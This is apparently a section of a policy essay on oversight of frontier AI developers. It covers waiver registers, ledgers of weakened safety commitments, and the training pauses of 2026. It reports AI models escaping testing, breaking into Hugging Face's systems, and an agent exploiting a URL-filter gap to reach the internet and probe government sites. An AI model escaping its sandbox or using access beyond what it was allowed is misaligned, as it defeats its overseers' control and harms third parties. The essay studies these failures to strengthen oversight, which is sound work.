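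Executives with a release date to meet are poor choices to approve waivers. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees emailed a warning to top executives months before OpenAI's models escaped from testing, and that the executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on the problems people report to it.

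| Approver | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Board committee | Can see secret material and stop a release at once | Learns most of what it knows from management |
| Outside auditor | Has technical skill and a reputation to protect | Sees what the developer lets it see |
| Regulator | Doesn't depend on the developer for its authority | No regulator has this power yet, and it might lack staff |

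A board committee is the quickest option to set up. OpenAI already has one for safety and security. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, notes that state attorneys general obtained commitments from the company on safety and security decisions, over which its nonprofit parent kept full control. That gives OpenAI's board more legal backing than most boards have. But a committee that hears about a waiver only from the people who want it is in the same position as the NASA managers who never saw the O-ring constraint.

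In November 2026 OpenAI invited four organisations to examine its work from inside, and Apollo was to send six people for four months. Apollo's head of research now complains that OpenAI has limited the assessment to "one part of one model's training", according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*. OpenAI calls this a mischaracterisation. Whoever is right, an auditor who has to negotiate for access can't be the only check on a waiver.

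*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* is the fullest recent plan for a regulator. It would have US government agencies define hazard levels and the safeguards each requires, as they do for nuclear sites and dangerous germs. It would also put independent examiners inside the companies. These examiners could read a waiver register every week. But the plan is only a proposal, and a new office might take years to recruit people who understand the evidence.

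Matching the approver to the rank is probably the most practical arrangement for now. An executive from outside the product team could approve waivers at ranks 2 and 3. For 1R, the board committee should decide after reading a written opinion from an auditor whose access it has guaranteed. At rank 1 there should be no waivers until a regulator exists that can refuse them, so a company that couldn't meet the requirement would have to delay. This division is a new proposal, and companies would resist the rule against rank 1 waivers most.

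### Where the comparison with NASA is weakest

NASA could say exactly what a shuttle part had to do, but many AI requirements are too vague to waive because nobody can tell whether the company is meeting them. Protective waivers help a little, since they make a company write down how it interprets an unclear rule before relying on that interpretation. They would also show which rules cause the most doubt. Better rules have to come from elsewhere, and one possible source is work with developers. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) sets out plans by Britain's AI Security Institute to develop practices with them that could later inform formal standards, although the institute isn't seeking to make these practices compulsory.

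AI models also change far faster than the shuttle did. OpenAI released its first model with a High cybersecurity rating on 5 February 2026, and its *Path to Astra* announced the first at the Critical level on 1 September, less than seven months later. Evidence that justified a waiver in February could be worthless by the summer, so the waiver should lapse when a new model arrives. This means more paperwork, and a company under pressure might copy the old reasons into a new form. An approver can check for that by asking what evidence in the request is newer than the last approval.

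A stronger objection is that a public list of missing safeguards would help attackers. OpenAI kept its full Safeguards Report for GPT-5.3-Codex private partly for this reason. A company could publish the five measures and the number of waivers at each rank, show the complete entries to its board and auditor, and release each entry some months after closing it. Until then, outsiders would have to trust the summary.

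Secrecy inside a company is harder to deal with, because a register depends on staff being willing to report that they aren't meeting a requirement. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed the week before, wrote that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak up. This is one side of a dispute, and they acknowledge that other versions are circulating. But if they are right, a short register at OpenAI would be very weak evidence that the company was meeting its requirements. It might help to let any employee propose an entry and to let the board see who rejected it.

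Lawyers would also object that a signed waiver looks like an admission that the company has broken its published framework, which California's SB 53 penalises. The law's good-faith exemption covers statements about compliance and doesn't appear to excuse the breach itself. One answer is to write the waiver procedure into the framework, so that a company with a properly approved waiver is still following its framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what counts as a violation, so a court might not accept this. The procedure could also make every promise optional, which is another reason to allow no waivers at rank 1. The state could help by announcing that it will treat a recorded exception more leniently than one that investigators discover.

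SB 53 already gives companies an incentive to write looser rules, and they can't solve that problem internally. A company that promised nothing precise would have an empty register and could look safer than one that honestly recorded twenty waivers. Publishing weakened requirements next to the waivers would expose a company that loosens its rules later, but not one whose rules were always loose.

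Only minimum standards that the company didn't write would deal with that. Gallagher suggests copying financial accounting, where an independent board writes the standards under a federal regulator's supervision. Gallagher also cites Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark's idea that the government should set the results it wants and let licensed private bodies compete to develop ways of achieving them, but neither system exists for AI.

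OpenAI now calls for compulsory national safety standards based on what models can do (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). When the company made a similar request to California in August, one expert told Fortune (2026) that it might also be protecting its lead, since tougher rules would hinder competitors. Legislators could adopt the standards and reduce that effect by applying them only to models above a set level of danger, regardless of developer.

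## What a ledger can and cannot show about erosion

Without published waiver registers, outsiders have to judge erosion mostly from published texts and from failures that happen to become public. Readers of this record often conflate four claims: that a developer's texts weakened, that its practice weakened, that the risk from its models rose, and that normalization of deviance was the cause. Any of the first three can be true while the other two are false, and each of the four needs its own evidence.

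### Four claims and the evidence for each

| Claim | What would support it | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The texts became weaker | Dated versions, compared with a fixed baseline | A commitment that moved to another document |
| Practice became weaker | Logs, test reports or inspections of the same safeguard at two dates | A failure that is older than its disclosure |
| Risk rose | Evidence at both dates on what the models can do, who can reach them and how well the safeguards hold | Better safeguards on much more dangerous models |
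| Normalization of deviance was the cause | Internal records in which staff accept a departure because earlier ones did no harm | Competition, legal advice or new evidence, any of which can lead to the same edit |

Version histories are direct evidence only on the first claim. xAI weakened its text when it deleted its limit on dishonesty, but the company may still run the test. Comparing versions would not have revealed that Anthropic's weapons filters were off on its contractors' platforms for nearly a year.

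Risk can rise even when a developer's written commitments stay the same and its practice improves. Zhu's collection contains no new version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework after April 2025. In August 2026, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI's upcoming model Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI also admitted that its monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools. For models above a set level of capability, it now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools. That is stricter than before, but the models are also far better at breaking into systems, and outsiders can't easily tell which change matters more.

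The fourth claim is the hardest to support. Vaughan could make her case about NASA because she could trace eight years of decisions about the boosters and the reasons engineers gave for them. The public record on AI developers seldom contains such reasons, and the best-known weakening doesn't fit her theory well. Anthropic openly dropped its general promise to pause, in one step, and explained that it was worried about competitors. That may have been a mistake, but it didn't happen because people gradually stopped noticing that they were departing from a commitment. Better evidence would be a series of internal approvals, each citing the last uneventful release. If the records instead showed that managers knowingly broke a rule to meet a deadline, that would be misconduct.

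### The training pauses of 2026

Developers slowed or stopped training for safety reasons three times in 2026, and someone who read only their frameworks would not have known about any of them.

After OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, in July, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and in mid-August its largest planned run was still on hold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) noted that the company had changed its practices while it was still rewriting its safety framework. These steps were only partly voluntary, because the existing framework promised a halt at the Critical level. Anthropic, however, argued that month that a pause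 on its most capable models would be unnecessary as long as it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

OpenAI's second pause had less basis in its written rules than the first. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models after agent bypasses internet* (2026) reports that on 20 September an AI agent was training on search tasks with a stored copy of the web and no access to the live internet. The agent found a gap in the filter that controls which web addresses a system can look up, and reached a public chatbot service. OpenAI stopped that run, and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It said its safety case had depended on the model being unable to get online. Yet OpenAI was still writing the rules that would require safety cases. On 28 September,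 during the pause, it said it was working on a framework to codify them.

The length of the pause depends on which dates are used. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a Reuters story, reports that training resumed on 1 October, eleven days after the incident. But the wider pause may have been shorter. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the decision to pause came a few hours after another disclosure on Friday 25 September, which would make the pause about six days. The Reuters story also dates the incident to 2 September, which would make it 29 days. OpenAI's own report, which IANS quotes, is the better source.

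A ledger should record a pause like this as two entries, because OpenAI's containment failed and the company then stopped work to repair it. The failure is evidence that OpenAI's practice had been weaker than the company believed, and the pause is evidence that it was willing to accept a delay to fix the problem. KSL reports that in October, after the repair, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, announced several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system.

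Anthropic's delay is the clearest case of a developer doing more than its weakened commitments required. On 30 November its chief executive, Amodei, announced that the company had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time, and that no incident prompted the decision. Nine months earlier the company had dropped its general promise to pause. Amodei calls such actions voluntary first steps that Anthropic hopes to formalise, so for now nobody could hold the company to a second delay.

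Outsiders can't easily check whether a pause in training is real. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and moved its computers to the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. An evaluator inside the company who could compare the original training schedule with records of computer use would be a better safeguard than relying on either guess.

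Even a real delay may barely change when dangerous models arrive. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports modelling by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that gives a median effect of only two to three days, which the group thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's research continues during the delay. Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model to develop better ones. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept this up throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later.

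These are medians from one group's model, and they measure only timing. Anthropic's stated aim was to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and six weeks of good security work could reduce risk a great deal without postponing anything. Someone would have to test the security in November and again in January to find out whether it did.

### How the entries can mislead

Suppose two developers each fail to operate eight of the safeguards they promised. One publishes most of its failures, while the other publishes almost nothing.

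| | Open developer | Closed developer |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards promised | 40 | 20 |
| Share not working | 20% | 40% |
| Safeguards not working | 8 | 8 |
| Share of those that outsiders learn about | 75% | 25% |
| Ledger entries | 6 | 2 |
| Entries per promise | 15% | 10% |
| Safeguards working | 32 | 12 |

The open developer has three times as many entries, although it has 20 more safeguards at work. Dividing by the number of promises, which seems the obvious correction, still puts it behind. The missing number is the share of failures that outsiders learn about, and a ledger doesn't contain it. An inspector could get round this by choosing ten promised safeguards at random from each company and testing them. On average the inspector would find two failures at the open developer and four at the closed one. (The example treats all safeguards as equally important and assumes that neither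 company has any it hasn't promised. A closed developer with more than 20 unannounced safeguards would come out ahead.)

The same mistake can make one company appear to be getting worse. If the open developer had twelve failures the year before and outsiders learned of a quarter of them, its ledger would have grown from three entries to six while its failures fell by a third. A ledger sorted by date of disclosure also makes August 2026 look like a bad month for Anthropic, because the gap in its filters was disclosed then, although Anthropic had already closed it. Sorting by the date of the failure avoids this second problem.

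Developers that promise little are harder to judge by drift. Of the twelve with a published framework, only seven have issued more than one numbered or dated version. The other five (Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and NVIDIA) have no recorded drift, so a ranking by drift would put them first. Yet Cohere's framework received SaferAI's lowest score. Companies that never published a framework would rank equally well. Any comparison of drift should therefore include each developer's starting level and list the companies that have no baseline.

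Someone who wants a particular answer can usually find a baseline that gives it. xAI's June 2026 framework looks clearly weaker on honesty than its August 2025 framework, which had a numerical limit, but much the same as the February 2025 draft, whose limits on test results were all placeholders. The rule of starting from the first published text that contains the commitment makes August 2025 the baseline, because a placeholder commits the company to nothing. Anyone who disagrees would have to dispute the rule and couldn't just pick another date.

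Weights are open to the same abuse. A keeper who assigns them after seeing the changes can make almost any company look good or bad, so it is safer to fix the weights first and publish the unweighted count as well. Zhu counts Microsoft's move from six-monthly to yearly reviews and the end of Anthropic's rule on pausing training as one weakening each, though few people would call them equal. The NASA waiver totals had a similar flaw, because a single type of problem could produce hundreds of entries.

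A ledger has to include new commitments to avoid exaggerating decline, but it will exaggerate improvement if it counts each one as a full gain. Even a statement that a company "may" do something counts as a commitment, so a company can add several without binding itself to much. The ledger's keeper should record how strong each new commitment is and, where possible, whether it serves the same purpose as one that disappeared.

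### Why developers announce weakenings less clearly

Zhu considers two explanations for the incomplete accounts that developers give of their revisions. The first is Vaughan's structural secrecy. One team edits the section on security, another edits the section on biological weapons, and whoever writes the announcement describes the revision by theme. Nobody sees all the changes together, so the account can be incomplete without anyone hiding anything. The second is decoupling, which Zhu takes from the organisational theorists John Meyer and Brian Rowan and from Nils Brunsson. An organisation maintains a formal structure for outsiders that is only loosely connected to its work, and describes the parts that make it look good.

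Specialisation alone should hide changes of every kind about equally, whereas an organisation mainly concerned with display should omit the unflattering ones.

Zhu finds some support for each explanation. Developers mentioned about a third of all changes only as part of a group, as one would expect from writers who think in themes. But on the strict measure they were less likely to mention weakenings than other changes, which fits decoupling better.

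The case for decoupling is weaker than it looks. The slant nearly vanishes on the lenient measure, where a gap as large as the observed one would arise by chance about 74 percent of the time. A company that wanted to impress outsiders would surely advertise new commitments first, yet by Zhu's figures developers clearly announced only 38 percent of them, compared with 48 percent of strengthenings and 30 percent of weakenings. xAI, which Zhu has to leave out of these rates because it published no accounts of its changes, said nothing about 23 strengthenings and 22 new commitments, which looks more like neglect than an attempt to impress outsiders.

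The slant can also arise without any intent to mislead. Zhu suggests that the people who write changelogs may favor the new measures, perhaps because they designed them, and so describe those measures in detail and the deletions in passing.

Internal company documents could distinguish between these explanations. If the drafters had a full list of changes and the published account left out mainly the weakenings, display would be the better explanation. If no such list existed, structural secrecy would be. Companies that sign the European code must also send the AI Office a changelog with every update, which offers a second test. A company that gave the regulator a complete list and the public a flattering one would be managing its image, while the same gaps in both would point to ignorance. A baseline would also help, since Zhu makes no comparison with other regulated standards and the slant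 may be common to corporate policies of all kinds.

### Whether exposure changes behaviour

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public evaluation, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or their relations with regulators. They also argue that when a comparison shows one company has made a commitment, others can't so easily call it impractical.

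The record for safety frameworks is less encouraging. xAI published its first model card about a month after Fortune's report on Grok 4, but it may already have been planning to, and later models again came without cards. After The Midas Project gave companies failing grades over the Seoul deadline, xAI was the only original signatory to deliver an overdue framework. Perhaps the clearest response to exposure came from Anthropic, which began checking its own evaluations for incidents two days after OpenAI disclosed one. No tracker was involved in that case.

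A small experiment would give better evidence of whether publicity helps. A ledger keeper who had found twenty gaps could write to the companies about all of them but at first publish only ten, chosen at random. If the companies corrected more of the published gaps than the unpublished ones over the next three months, publicity probably helped. With twenty cases, the experiment could detect only a large effect, and the keeper couldn't fairly delay publishing anything urgent.

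A public list of broken promises may also do harm, because it gives companies a reason to make fewer promises and to make them vaguer. xAI had a limit on dishonesty that outsiders could check, and later replaced it with vaguer wording. That fits this worry, but a single case can't show why xAI made the change.

A ledger can reduce this harm if each row is a safeguard that every developer should have. Each company would get one of four marks for each safeguard: never promised, promised but unconfirmed, promised but missing, or confirmed in practice. A company that promised an outside audit and held it late would rank above one that never mentioned audits. Companies could still get credit for empty promises, so the ledger's keeper should count a promise only if it is precise enough that someone could show the company broke it.

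### Drift and later incidents

If textual drift leads to accidents, developers whose frameworks weakened most should later have more or worse incidents. Zhu's study doesn't test this, and it is unclear whether any other study has. Testing it well would be difficult because only seven developers have versions to compare, and more capable models probably cause both more incidents and more revisions. Companies also differ in how much they disclose. KSL reports that OpenAI informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, after a broad review that a less thorough company might never have carried out.

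Working backwards from each incident would avoid some of these problems. An investigator would identify the safeguard that should have prevented the incident, then check whether the developer had weakened the commitment behind it. The 2026 cases give little sign that weakened commitments led to incidents. OpenAI's framework had apparently not changed for fifteen months when its models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI attributed the September escape to a gap in its network restrictions, and Anthropic's filters were off because of a setting. These are only three cases, and the explanations come largely from the companies. But if they are typical, the next serious incident is more likely to result from a safeguard that nobody has checked than from a weakened commitment.
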